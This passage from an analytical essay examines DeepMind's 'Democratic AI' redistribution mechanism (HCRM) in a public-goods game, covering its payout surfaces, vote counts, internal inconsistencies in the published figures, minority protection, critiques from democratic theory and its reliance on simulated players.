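The strict egalitarian surface is a single colour. The other two depend only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so points with the same colour lie on straight lines that fan out from the bottom left corner. The liberal egalitarian surface is identical in all five endowment conditions because *e* doesn't appear in its formula. The libertarian surface gives the head player a larger share as the tail players get poorer. When everybody contributes the same fraction of their endowment, the head player's libertarian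 share is 25 per cent with equal endowments, 45.5 per cent in (10, 4, 4, 4) and 62.5 per cent in (10, 2, 2, 2).

A few points from the (10, 4, 4, 4) surfaces show the differences. The last column gives the values for the invented squared rule, assuming the three tail players give the same amount.

| Head gives | Each tail player gives | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Squared rule |
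|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 45.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 40% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 29.4% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 1.3% |

The published surfaces of HCRM are colour plots without numbers like these. Balaguer and colleagues compared their own learned rule, HCMD-zero, with HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, and described the difference in words. They say both learned rules enlarge the regions where low contributions earn little, and they liken the resulting shape to a ReLU, a function common in neural networks that stays at zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line.

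HCRM also responds more sharply to contributions than human referees do. In a further experiment with (10, 4, 4, 4), Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees and had each of them divide a group's fund round by round. The human referees gave the head player a very low payout less often than HCRM did (*P* < 0.005). They also raised tail players' payouts less in response to generous giving. A human referee can't feasibly rule on 1,375 combinations, so the team drew the human payout surface only from contributions that occurred in the games. For a fair comparison, they redrew HCRM's surface the same way, so it differs slightly from the exhaustive one.

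### An incentive to compete

Payouts leave out the coins a player keeps, so Koster and colleagues also plotted returns, on a scale from 0 to 20 coins, with separate plots for head and tail players. The libertarian plots are straight stripes because a player's return under that rule is *e* + 0.6*c*, which does not depend on anyone else's contribution. Koster and colleagues conclude from the HCRM plots that the rule gives head and tail players a strong incentive "to compete to contribute more".

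Players have nothing to compete over under the libertarian rule. They do once a player's share depends steeply on giving more than the others. An extra coin in the fund costs the giver 1 coin and changes their payout by

1.6 × (their share) + (the fund) × (the rise in their share per coin).

Suppose four players each have 10 coins and give 5. The fund is worth 32 coins and each share is a quarter, so the first term is 0.4. To recover the remaining 0.6 coins, the giver's share has to rise by about 1.9 percentage points for the extra coin. Under equal sharing, the share doesn't change. Under the libertarian rule, it rises by 3.75 points per coin, for a total return of 1.6 coins. Under the squared rule, it rises by 7.5 points per coin, for a total return of 2.8. The additional gain comes out of the other players' payouts, which gives them a reason to contribute more too.

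It is harder to see how the head player can have a strong incentive to contribute everywhere on the surface. If HCRM paid strictly by relative contribution, the head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) would do better to keep all 10 coins when the tail players give everything. Giving everything is worthwhile only if the head player gets back more than 10 of the 35.2 coins then in the fund, or 28.4 per cent. In (10, 2, 2, 2), the share has to be more than 39.1 per cent. So either the head player's incentive disappears in that corner of the surface, or HCRM pays head players more there than their relative contribution would justify. The paper describes the policy as only "broadly" liberal egalitarian, which allows for both.

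A rule can more easily give the head player an incentive to contribute when the tail players give little. Even under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) does better by giving everything than by giving nothing, as long as the tail players give less than about 56 per cent of their endowments on average. In (10, 2, 2, 2), the limit is about 29 per cent. A rule can therefore provide a strong incentive over much of the surface but a weak one, or none, where the tail players give the most.

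### What the averages hide

In the journal article, Koster and colleagues write that HCRM can be "transparently described in just two dimensions". This is too strong, because the learned rule is a function of four contributions and changes with the endowment condition. A payout surface is a projection of that function and leaves out some of the information in it.

Under the hand-written rules, the head player's share depends on the tail players' contributions only through their total, so the projection loses nothing about that share. HCRM doesn't have to work this way, and a rule that is especially hard on low givers probably won't. For example, under the squared rule in (10, 4, 4, 4), if the head player gives 5 coins and each tail player gives 2, the head player gets 25 per cent of the fund. If the tail players instead give 4, 2 and 0, the head player gets 16.7 per cent. The tail players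 give 6 coins in total in both cases, so both fall in the same cell of the surface, which would show only an average.

The surface also leaves out how the tail players' part of the fund is divided among them. In the second case, for example, the squared rule pays 66.7 per cent of the fund to the tail player who gave 4 coins, 16.7 per cent to the one who gave 2 and nothing to the one who gave nothing. Three of the four players are tail players, so much of the free riding in these games may well be one tail player relying on the others. The surface can't show how HCRM treats that kind of free riding.

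Because HCRM treats all positions alike, swapping two tail players' contributions doesn't change the head player's share. That reduces the 1,375 combinations in (10, 4, 4, 4) to 385 that could give the head player different shares, still well over twice the number of cells in the surface. Koster and colleagues also seem to have become more cautious about how simple HCRM is. In the preprint, they call it about as complex as the human theories of justice, but in the journal they call it more complex, though still possible to put into words.

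Outsiders also can't easily look up the missing values, because the description of Koster and colleagues' public repository doesn't mention a copy of the trained network. The experimental data there should still help. HCRM is a fixed function, so each round that people played under it gives the exact payouts for one set of contributions.

### Half the endowment is not a cut-off

The preprint cites scatter plots of games between real people for its claim about half the endowment. Each dot shows the contributions and payouts of one head player, or the average for three tail players, over a single game. The dots therefore pool the tail players, as the surfaces do, and also the ten rounds. A head player who gave 3 coins in every round has the same average contribution as one who gave 10 coins in three rounds and nothing in the other seven, although HCRM might have paid them very differently.

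The design of the network means the claim can't be literally true of every round. Suppose four players with 10 coins each all give 20 per cent, or 2 coins. The fund is worth 12.8 coins. HCRM has to pay out all of it, and has to pay the same amount to players with the same endowment and contribution. Each player therefore gets 3.2 coins, which is 1.6 times what they gave and as much as the libertarian rule would pay. HCRM can't penalise any of them, even though they all gave far less than half their endowment.

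The cut-off also fails when endowments are unequal. The four players split the whole fund, so whenever there is money in it, at least one of them receives 25 per cent or more. This is true even if all four gave less than half of their endowments.

The finished HCMD-zero rule can still pay a player who contributes nothing. Balaguer and colleagues nevertheless state the cut-off most literally, interpreting the rule as a threshold below which contributions count as defection and "get no returns from the pool". In their own figures, with tail endowments of 8 coins and tail players giving 2 coins, a head player who gave nothing received 6.1 per cent of the fund, down from about 17 per cent at the fourth pass. If each tail player gave 2 coins, the fund was worth 9.6 coins and the head player received about 0.6. The liberal egalitarian rule would have paid that player nothing.

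HCRM can't pay zero either, since its shares are always positive. A complete free rider therefore does no worse under HCRM than under the liberal egalitarian rule, if contributions are the same. The difference must lie in how HCRM treats people who give only a little. The squared rule illustrates one possibility. If four players have 10 coins each, and three give everything while the fourth gives 3, the liberal egalitarian rule pays the fourth player 4.8 coins, a gain of 1.8. The squared rule pays that player 1.5 coins, a loss of 1.5.

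The half-endowment threshold in the verbal account is best taken as a summary of actual play, where low givers were often grouped with people who gave more. It leaves open whether the penalty depends on a fixed level of giving or on how a player compares with the rest of the group. A useful test would be a round in which three equally endowed players give 20 per cent and the fourth gives 40 per cent. If HCRM treats all giving below half much the same, the four payouts should be close together. If payouts depend on comparison with the group, the fourth player should receive much more than the others, as under the squared rule, which would give them 57 per cent of the fund.

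### What the missing memory bought

HCRM has no memory and, as Koster and colleagues point out, doesn't change over time, so one payout surface covers all ten rounds of a game. With memory, the payout for a given set of contributions could depend on earlier rounds, and each possible history would need its own surface.

The team also counts fair treatment as a benefit. HCRM applies the same standard to everyone, and it ignores the order in which players are listed, so it couldn't adopt a policy such as never paying Player 2. The privacy argument needs qualifying, because the network receives each player's endowment and contribution for the current round. An institution running such a rule would therefore need to know what everyone has and gives, even though the team writes that the network's input concerns the distribution of contributions and not those of individuals.

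Because the mechanism has no memory, it also can't do most of what people do to keep each other honest, such as warning someone before withholding money or going easy on a reliable contributor who gives little in one round. According to the paper, the network might infer roughly how far a game has progressed if people tend to give different amounts early and late, but identical contributions always lead to identical payouts.

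Koster and colleagues don't report a version of HCRM with memory, so nobody knows how many votes it lost by not having one. The human referees could take earlier rounds into account and still won fewer votes than HCRM, but they had far less practice. In some games, leaving out memory isn't practical. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a common pool that can run dry, and its network has memory because the policy had to depend on past contributions and on what was left in the pool.

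### Which referee seemed more transparent

After voting, and before the last four rounds, the players answered seven questions comparing the two referees they had met. One asked which would be "more transparent or predictable". They had to choose A or B. Koster and colleagues report that players considered HCRM more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarian and the rational mechanism, the rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own return. The researchers claim no such advantage over the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule.

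The result for the strict egalitarian rule is peculiar, and the paper calls it "perhaps incongruous". No rule is easier to describe than equal shares, and the players had already played the tutorial under it.

One explanation is that the wording combines two different things, since a rule can be transparent without being predictable. Under equal sharing, a player's payout depends on what the others give, which the player can't see in advance. If all four players have equal endowments, someone who contributes 5 of 10 coins could receive from 2 to 14 coins. HCRM's payouts also depend on the others, but they reward a player's own giving, and people may have had that in mind when they called it predictable. By the same reasoning, the libertarian rule should seem the most predictable, since it always returns 1.6 coins for each coin given.

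The players may also have given the referee they had just voted for high marks on everything, including transparency, because they liked what it paid them. Their answers to the transparency question, like most of their other answers, predicted their votes, and HCRM beat both strict egalitarian and the rational mechanism in those votes.

Either way, the answers are weak evidence that HCRM is readable. The players judged it after seeing its payouts for ten rounds, and the experimenters never asked them to state the rule or predict its payouts in a new case.

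## How people voted

Koster and colleagues trained HCRM to win simulated votes, then tested it by having real people play under it and under a rival and vote between the two. Experiment 2 compared HCRM with the three hand-written rules in all five endowment conditions, Experiment 3 compared it with the rational mechanism, and Experiment 4 compared it with people who decided the payouts. HCRM won more votes overall than every rival, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and came mostly from games in which everyone had the same endowment.

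### A lottery weighted by votes

The team counterbalanced the order of the two ten-round blocks, so HCRM came first for some groups and second for others. Players learned at the end of the tutorial that they would vote. The voting screen identified the two referees only by a letter, a symbol and a colour.

A lottery decided which referee returned for the last four rounds. Each referee's chance equalled its share of the group's four votes, so a referee with three votes had a 75 per cent chance. Each vote added 25 percentage points to a referee's chance, however the other players voted. Voting for the referee they liked less would only make a worse result more likely, so players could not gain by voting strategically.

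A majority vote between two options also gives voters no reason to vote strategically, but many votes don't affect the result. With four voters and a coin toss to break ties, a vote matters only when the other three split two to one. Under the lottery, every vote affects each option's chance of winning. Tacchetti and colleagues later wrote that the study combined votes with "a simple majority rule", but the methods section of the 2022 article describes the lottery. Balaguer and colleagues did use a majority vote in HCMD-zero, and participants then played ten more rounds under the winning rule.

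The stakes were modest. If a player expected to earn one more coin a round under referee A than under referee B, voting for A was worth one coin on average, which was 25 per cent of the four extra coins.

The four votes in a group aren't independent, because the players went through the same two games. If one player gives nothing during a block, the other three may all vote against that block's referee. A standard binomial test treats the four votes as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Koster and colleagues therefore used a permutation test that randomly reverses either all of a group's votes or none of them, which keeps the correlation within the group. A group that split three to one for HCRM either stays as it is or becomes one to three. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the *P* value is the share of shuffles in which HCRM did at least as well as in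 the real vote.

### The count

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues give the number of votes HCRM received in each condition:

| Endowment condition | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 84/148 (56.8%) | 92/148 (62.2%) | 162/372 (43.5%) |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 121/172 (70.3%) | 96/144 (66.7%) | 172/332 (51.8%) |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 93/148 (62.8%) | 91/156 (58.3%) | 191/328 (58.2%) |
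| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 99/144 (68.8%) | 92/160 (57.5%) | 186/364 (51.1%) |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 116/164 (70.7%) | 79/132 (59.8%) | 240/372 (64.5%) |
| Total | 513/776 (66.1%) | 450/740 (60.8%) | 951/1,768 (53.8%) |

HCRM beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules in all five conditions, and both overall results are significant (*P* < 0.001). The egalitarian rule may have started at a disadvantage, because players already knew equal sharing from the tutorial and then saw its referee take no action.

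The team expected the liberal egalitarian rule to be the hardest to beat because it had won their simulated tournament. They recruited more than twice as many players for the contest against it, since a close result takes more data to confirm. They set recruitment targets beforehand and did not stop early when the results looked good.

The simulations ranked the three rivals correctly but got several of the margins wrong. Against the libertarian rule, HCRM won a larger share of votes from real people than from virtual players in every condition. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, its share of virtual votes barely varied between conditions, while its share of real votes ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. Some of that spread is sampling noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap at equal endowments, where HCRM won 51.9 per cent of virtual votes and 64.5 per cent of real ones.

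### A total that doesn't add up

In the article, Koster and colleagues report that HCRM received 951 of 1,744 votes (54.5 per cent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. The counts for the five conditions also add up to 951 votes for HCRM, but out of 1,768 (53.8 per cent). The totals differ by 24 votes, or six groups.

Other numbers in the article fit the larger total, 1,768. According to the article, 4,776 people took part in Experiments 1 to 3. Subtracting the 756 players in Experiment 1 and the 736 in Experiment 3 leaves 3,284 for Experiment 2. Of these, 776 compared HCRM with equal sharing and 740 compared it with the libertarian rule, which leaves 1,768. A total of 1,744 would leave the three experiments 24 people short of 4,776.

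The article's percentages for parts of this contest also match the table. HCRM won 47.4 per cent of the vote in the two most unequal conditions combined (334 of 704), 54.5 per cent in the next two (377 of 692) and 64.5 per cent with equal endowments (240 of 372). These vote totals again sum to 1,768.

So 1,744 is probably a slip in the text, and 53.8 per cent is the better figure. This check relies on published totals, but a recount of the individual votes in DeepMind's released data would show which figure is right. The slip need not affect the *P* value, because the permutation test uses each group's votes, not the printed total.

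The article has two smaller inconsistencies of the same kind. It gives the number of players in Experiment 2 as 2,508, the sum of 740 and 1,768, which omits everyone who compared HCRM with equal sharing. It also gives HCRM's range against equal sharing as 56.0 to 67.0 per cent, but the range in the preprint's table is 56.8 to 70.7 per cent. None of the inconsistencies changes which rule won overall.

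### Where the lead came from

HCRM beat the liberal egalitarian rule by 951 votes to 817, a lead of 134. With equal endowments it won by 240 to 132, a lead of 108. In the four unequal conditions combined it won by 711 to 685, a lead of 26, with 50.9 per cent of the vote. If votes were independent, a lead of 26 would often occur by chance between two equally popular rules.

HCRM's one large win over the liberal egalitarian rule came when players had equal endowments, a condition in which that rule and the libertarian rule pay the same amounts. Pooling the votes against both rules in that condition gives HCRM 319 of 504, or 63.3 per cent, a solid majority over proportional payouts. Where endowments differed, players liked HCRM about as much as the liberal egalitarian rule, which fits on one line.

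In (10, 2, 2, 2), HCRM lost to the liberal egalitarian rule by 162 votes to 210. Koster and colleagues don't discuss this result separately in the article. They combine it with (10, 4, 4, 4), where HCRM was slightly ahead, and report no reliable difference (47.4 per cent of votes for HCRM, *P* = 0.897). That *P* value comes from a one-tailed test, which can show that HCRM did better than its rival but not that it did worse. In the preprint, they give *P* = 0.19 for the same combined votes, apparently from a two-tailed test, which can detect a difference in either direction.

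A standard two-tailed binomial test on (10, 2, 2, 2) alone gives *P* of about 0.015. Correlation within groups could make the true value larger, but the evidence points towards the liberal egalitarian rule rather than a tie. The preprint also mentions simulations in which that rule was best for (10, 2, 2, 2), which is hard to reconcile with its table of virtual votes, where HCRM won 51.3 per cent in the same condition.

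HCRM's share of the vote didn't rise steadily with equality either. It won 58.2 per cent when the tail players had 6 coins and 51.1 per cent when they had 8.

### Against human referees

The hand-written rules are fixed formulas, and a person who could watch the game and respond to it might do better than any of them. Experiment 4 tested this with 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game. They trained for 30 to 60 minutes, starting with a tutorial and a 14-question quiz. Each then divided the fund among virtual players in three blocks of ten rounds, and learned after each block how many virtual votes they had won against HCRM. They then took a second quiz and played five practice rounds before the real game. They averaged 94.6 per cent on the second quiz, so they understood the mechanics well.

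Each referee then served one group of new players (244 players in all), who also played a block under HCRM. A referee earned £2 for each vote. All groups played the (10, 4, 4, 4) condition. The team chose it because it had been difficult for HCRM, and because a referee there has to satisfy both the head player, who has the most coins to give, and the tail players, who have the most votes. They did not use (10, 2, 2, 2), where tail players can give only 0, 1 or 2 coins.

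Without a delay, HCRM would have decided faster than the human referees, and players might have preferred it for that reason alone. The team therefore delayed its decisions, using response times from a pilot with human referees. HCRM ended up slightly slower, averaging 40 seconds to the human referees' 33, so speed can't explain a preference for HCRM. Faster human referees also did not win reliably more votes than slower ones.

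HCRM won 62.4 per cent of the votes according to the article, or 63.3 per cent according to the preprint's main text. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of the 219 votes cast, so the team may have averaged over groups. Another 25 players dropped out without voting, which affected 18 of the 61 games. Bots that contributed at random took their places, so the remaining players in those games judged the referees in groups where some contributions were random. In the 43 complete games, HCRM won 62.2 per cent of 172 votes, so the dropouts made little difference to the result.

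In the authors' account, the human referees lost by being too even-handed, with payouts that followed contributions less closely than HCRM's did.

Koster and colleagues call the referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But the referees had only three blocks of practice, which is very little compared with HCRM's training, and they had to improvise a division about every 33 seconds. The result is also an average over 61 people of varying skill, so it doesn't show how the best of them would have done over many groups.

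The earlier votes suggest that people could have done much better by writing down a rule. In the same endowment condition, the liberal egalitarian formula won 48.2 per cent of the vote against HCRM, while the human referees won about 38 per cent. Different people voted in the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is about two and a half standard errors if votes are treated as independent. A referee who had applied the formula each round would probably have won almost as many votes as HCRM. Experiment 4 is good evidence that, in one condition, HCRM wins more votes than briefly trained people who divide money by judgement, but it doesn't show that people can't design a comparable rule.

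### What groups earned and how evenly

The training rewarded only popularity. Koster and colleagues also measured how much the group earned and how evenly the earnings were shared, two outcomes economists usually care about.

The paper defines surplus as the players' total returns divided by their total endowments. The fund grows by 60 per cent, so surplus is 1 plus 0.6 times the fraction of the group's coins that goes into the fund. It runs from 1, when nobody gives, to 1.6, when everybody gives everything. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient of the players' total returns, which is 0 when all four earn the same. The endowments have a Gini coefficient of 0.38 in (10, 2, 2, 2), which the paper compares to present-day Russia, and about 0.20 in (10, 4, 4, 4).

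Applying these measures to the simple cases in (10, 4, 4, 4) shows how the two goals can conflict:

| Rule | What players give | Surplus | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Libertarian | Everything | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Tail players everything, head player nothing | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Everything | 1.60 | 0 |

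The first three rows show how selfish players would behave. With such players, the libertarian rule makes the group as rich as possible but leaves inequality unchanged, while the liberal egalitarian rule halves inequality but produces a smaller surplus. A rule that led the head player to give more without paying that player much more could improve on both.

Koster and colleagues say that HCRM achieved a favourable trade-off between surplus and equality. They support this with plots that show each game as a dot, placed by its surplus and its Gini coefficient. They don't give averages, or any test of HCRM's surplus or inequality against the three hand-written rules. The only surplus comparison they report in numbers is with the rational mechanism, under which groups earned less than under HCRM. Whether the trade-off is favourable also depends on how much surplus one would give up for how much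 equality, which they don't specify. The claim is plausible but less well supported than the vote counts.

Total contributions had no reliable effect in the regression on real votes, so a larger surplus doesn't seem to have won votes by itself. It may still have won some by raising players' own payouts.

### The player who is always outnumbered

A rule can win the vote by favoring the three tail players at the head player's expense. Koster and colleagues themselves raise this old objection to majority rule, often called the tyranny of the majority.

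A vote also doesn't measure how much each voter gains or loses. Suppose a rule discourages the head player from giving, leaving that player 3 coins a round worse off and each of the three tail players half a coin better off. The group loses 1.5 coins a round, but the rule wins three votes to one.

Koster and colleagues plot the head players' votes separately from the tail players' votes in each condition, but they give no counts for either group, and their tests cover all the votes together. The totals don't show whether head players supported a rule, because a rule that every head player opposes still gets half of all votes if two thirds of the tail players support it. In (10, 4, 4, 4), HCRM won 96 of 144 votes against the libertarian rule. That result would be possible even if all 36 head players had voted against HCRM, as long as 96 of the 108 tail players had voted for it.

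Many head players had a reason to prefer the libertarian rule, which returns them 16 coins if they give everything. The separate votes are also noisy. The contests with equal sharing and with the libertarian rule had only 33 to 43 head players per condition, so the standard error on the head players' vote share is about 8 percentage points. The contest with the liberal egalitarian rule had 82 to 93, so the standard error there is about 5 points.

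Koster and colleagues consider the problem of a majority overriding a minority "less acute" in this game because the minority is the richest player. They chose the endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They make the same point in their announcement on DeepMind's website, and add that more work is needed on trading off the preferences of majorities and minorities.

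This defends the result to anyone who accepts taking from the better-off to help the worse-off, but it relies on a moral judgement that the method was supposed to leave to the voters. The head player got 10 coins by chance, so redistributing that advantage takes away nothing the player worked for, though the player also did nothing to deserve being outvoted.

In their second reply, they concede that the method could favour the majority in other uses, where the minority might be poor. They suggest changing the training objective to protect the minority, much as laws protect minorities from ordinary votes. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues mention hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, without endorsing or rejecting them. Such constraints would be easy to add to the objective, but somebody would have to choose them, which is the problem voting was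 meant to solve.

The game gives the head player some protection, because the fund shrinks without that player's coins. With endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2), a rule that leads the head player to stop contributing can't raise surplus above about 1.23. This protection depends on the minority being productive and free to withhold its money, so a poor minority would not have it.

The lottery also protected the minority. If the three tail players voted one way and the head player the other, the head player's choice still had a one-in-four chance of being played again, whereas under a strict majority vote it would have had no chance. The training objective did not protect the minority in this way, because it added up votes without regard to who cast them.

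### Whether a popular rule is a democratic one

Political theorists raised a separate objection to the name "Democratic AI". In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) argue that the method is experimental economics combined with machine learning, and that finding the most popular policy is only one part of democracy. They worry that the label makes the concept of democracy shallower and makes it easier for experts and the companies that own the technology to govern.

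They draw on several accounts of what else democracy involves. Joseph Schumpeter saw it as elections in which leaders compete to govern. Robert Dahl stressed organised groups that press their members' interests. Deliberative democrats, following Jürgen Habermas, want decisions to rest on the strength of arguments, and expect people to change their minds as they discuss. Chantal Mouffe sees conflict, emotion and identity as legitimate parts of politics.

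The players contributed in private and didn't propose rules, argue for them or ask for amendments. They chose between two options that the researchers had selected. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues count this selection as a safeguard, because people keep some control by deciding which mechanisms compete with the AI's. The selection also gives the researchers power over the outcome. HCRM beat three alternatives, but this doesn't show that it would beat one the players weren't offered.

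The deliberative objection seems the most relevant to the results. Participants voted after twenty rounds without discussion, and the experiment can't show whether talking to each other would have changed their votes. If it would have, the votes are a poor guide to what they would settle on. The head player might have persuaded others that a rule was driving down contributions, or the tail players might have agreed on an even harsher one. Tacchetti and colleagues accept much of this criticism in their 2025 review. They write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership, and they hope that language technology will help people to deliberate as well as vote.

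The 2022 team presents its method as a way to find candidate policies and leaves the decision to adopt one to elected people. It never proposed putting HCRM in charge of anything. This answers the charge of handing government to machines better than it answers the complaint about the name. Neither criticism affects the vote counts, which show which of two rules players preferred after trying both.

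### Who voted, and on what

The team recruited voters through two crowdsourcing platforms, Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded no personal information, so nobody can check whether support for HCRM varied with income, age or politics, or reweight the votes to match a national population. They kept lists to stop people from taking part twice, but could not be certain that nobody did, because they used two platforms and did not know participants' identities.

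Experiments 2 and 3 included only games that all four players finished, so the results contain no votes from people who quit because they were bored or annoyed with a referee. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully in future, for instance by sampling the people a policy would affect or selecting representatives by lot.

The setting was also narrow. Players received their endowments by chance, and people may feel differently about redistributing earned money. The players were strangers who played briefly for small sums and could not talk, switch groups or change the rule partway through.

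Players also judged each referee by its payouts, without an explanation of its rule. Koster and colleagues note that people often behave differently when they learn about a choice from a description instead of from experience, and that their response to a description might depend on its wording. They also think players might have preferred a human referee simply for being human, if they had known which referee was human. Real voters usually hear a description of a policy and know who proposed it before they live under it.

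## Whether the rule depends on the simulated players

During training, HCRM divided money only among neural networks that imitate people. These imitations contain errors, and a rule optimised to win their votes will fit those errors as well as real human behaviour. For instance, if the virtual players kept contributing under payouts that would discourage real people, training would push the rule towards those payouts. HCRM did well enough with real voters to show that such errors didn't ruin it, but that result doesn't show how much of the rule came from the way people behave and how much from quirks of the simulation.

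In Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues trained a second network by the same method, but replaced the simulated players that imitated people with ones that tried to earn as many coins as possible. They called the result the rational mechanism. New groups then played under both rules and voted between them. If people just learn to maximise their earnings, the human data were unnecessary and the two rules should be about equally popular.

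### Players who only want coins

Each rational player starts a block with a number *g*, called generosity, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The player contributes

*c* = *e* / (1 + exp(−*g*)).

A player with *g* = 0 gives half of the endowment, and values from −1 to 1 correspond to giving 27 to 73 per cent. After each round, the player works out how a slightly larger contribution would have changed their return if everyone else had given the same, and moves *g* in the profitable direction:

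new *g* = *g* + *α* × ∂(*y* + *e* − *c*)/∂*g*.

The learning rate *α* varies from player to player and averages 3. (The equation in the preprint leaves out *α*, but Koster and colleagues describe it as the rate at which contributions change.)

These players know the redistribution rule exactly, whereas people had to infer it from payouts. They also consider only the current round, and they move towards their best choice in steps. Suppose a head player with *α* = 3 starts by giving half its coins under equal sharing, where each coin given costs the player 0.6 coins. If the formula counts money in units of 10 coins, as the inputs to the virtual players do, this player gives 39 per cent in the second round and about 7 per cent in the tenth. That fits the team's stated aim for players to settle near the end of a block. A tail player with 2 coins and the same *α* still gives about 32 per cent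 in the tenth round. Rich players learn faster than poor ones because the size of each step depends on the coins at stake.

Koster and colleagues had the rational players vote by the same formula as the virtual players, so as not to put the rational mechanism at an undue disadvantage. The two training procedures therefore differed in how the simulated players contributed, and Experiment 3 can't show whether the voting formula shaped HCRM. This also made the rational players slightly inconsistent, since they chose contributions to maximise their returns, including the coins they kept, but voted on payouts alone.

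### A rule that neglected the head player

When endowments were unequal, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players and paid little to the head player, a policy Koster and colleagues call radical. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players. The 184 groups produced a smaller surplus under this rule than under HCRM (*t* = 7.96, *P* < 0.001).

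HCRM won 421 of the 736 votes, or 57.2 per cent (*P* < 0.001). The preprint gives the votes by condition:

| Endowment condition | Votes for HCRM | Share |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 82/148 | 55.4% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 74/144 | 51.4% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 96/144 | 66.7% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 98/152 | 64.5% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 71/148 | 48.0% |

HCRM finished 106 votes ahead of the rational mechanism, and 92 of those came from (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8), so neglecting the head player clearly lost votes when that player was moderately richer than the others. The evidence is much weaker for Koster and colleagues' claim that the rational mechanism's approach failed "even in the most unequal endowment conditions". In (10, 2, 2, 2) and (10, 4, 4, 4) combined, the rational mechanism lost by only 156 votes to 136, a margin that two equally popular rules would often produce by chance.

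The policy is odd even for a simulation full of selfish players. A selfish head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) will give all 10 coins if the rule pays back slightly more than 10. If everyone contributes everything, the fund is worth 35.2 coins, which leaves almost 25.2 for the tail players, or about 8.4 each. If the head player gives nothing, the tail players get only the proceeds of their own coins, 6.4 each. In (10, 2, 2, 2) the figures are 5.2 and 3.2. So a rule designed only to please the tail players should still pay the head player enough to keep contributing.

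Koster and colleagues don't explain why training produced something else. It may have stopped at a solution that small changes to the weights couldn't improve, even though a very different rule would have won more simulated votes. They tried other learning rates and starting levels of generosity for the rational players, and found that mechanisms trained with the chosen settings carried over best to players with other settings, though these comparisons were between simulations.

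This weakens the paper's lesson from Experiment 3, that human data may be crucial when AI designs mechanisms. Real head players stopped giving when giving didn't pay, as selfish players would, so their reaction is poor evidence that people depart from self-interest in a way that only imitation could capture. The experiment does show that the procedure with human data produced a more popular rule than the one without it, but a better-trained rational mechanism might have done better.

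With equal endowments, people split almost evenly between the two rules (*P* = 0.617). Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts from the same position. HCRM had its clearest success in this condition, winning about 63 per cent of the votes against proportional payouts. If people's preferences were consistent, the rational mechanism, which tied with HCRM, would have beaten proportional payouts too, although the team didn't hold that vote. Training could apparently produce whatever players liked about HCRM in equal groups without using any data on how people contribute.

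### Where the forecasts went wrong

The virtual players' votes served as forecasts of the real ones. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the two compare as follows:

| Endowment condition | HCRM's share, virtual players | HCRM's share, real players | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 51.3% | 43.5% | −7.8 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 51.0% | 51.8% | +0.8 |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 51.6% | 58.2% | +6.6 |
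| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 51.5% | 51.1% | −0.4 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 51.9% | 64.5% | +12.6 |

If a rule succeeded because of errors in the simulation, it should do worse with real people than with virtual players. Across three hand-written rivals and five endowment conditions, HCRM won a larger share of real votes than of virtual ones in 11 of 15 contests. This is good evidence that it didn't succeed mainly by exploiting the simulator. Its largest shortfall was in the (10, 2, 2, 2) condition against the liberal egalitarian rule, the opponent it had trained against, where it narrowly won the virtual vote but lost the real one.

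Even if all four members of every group had voted alike, the standard error at equal endowments would be about 5 points, less than half the gap. The shortfall in (10, 2, 2, 2) is less certain. It is about three standard errors if the votes were independent, but only about one and a half if the members of each group voted alike.

The simulation underestimated support for HCRM when endowments were equal, and the voting formula is a more likely cause than a shortage of data. The virtual players had trained on three times as many blocks with equal endowments as with (10, 2, 2, 2). The formula leaves out, for example, a voter's approval of withholding money from free riders, and the regression by Koster and colleagues left part of HCRM's real support against this rule unexplained. Such approval would explain the underestimate, but not why the simulation overestimated support for HCRM in (10, 2,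 2, 2).

The published data should make it possible to locate the fault. One could put real players' payouts into the voting formula and compare its predictions with their votes. If the formula predicted the votes well, the error would have to lie in how the virtual players contributed.

### Imitating people under a rule they have never met

A network can imitate past games perfectly and still mispredict what people will do under a new rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a general paradox of designing mechanisms for people. A designer needs good models of human behaviour to find a successful rule, but can build those models only after people have played under that rule.

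They also point out that imitation misses jumps from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. Their example is the telephone, which few people want until enough others have one. Similarly, a group in the investment game might shift from everyone holding back to everyone giving under a sufficiently different rule. Networks trained only on groups that never made that shift would have little basis for predicting it.

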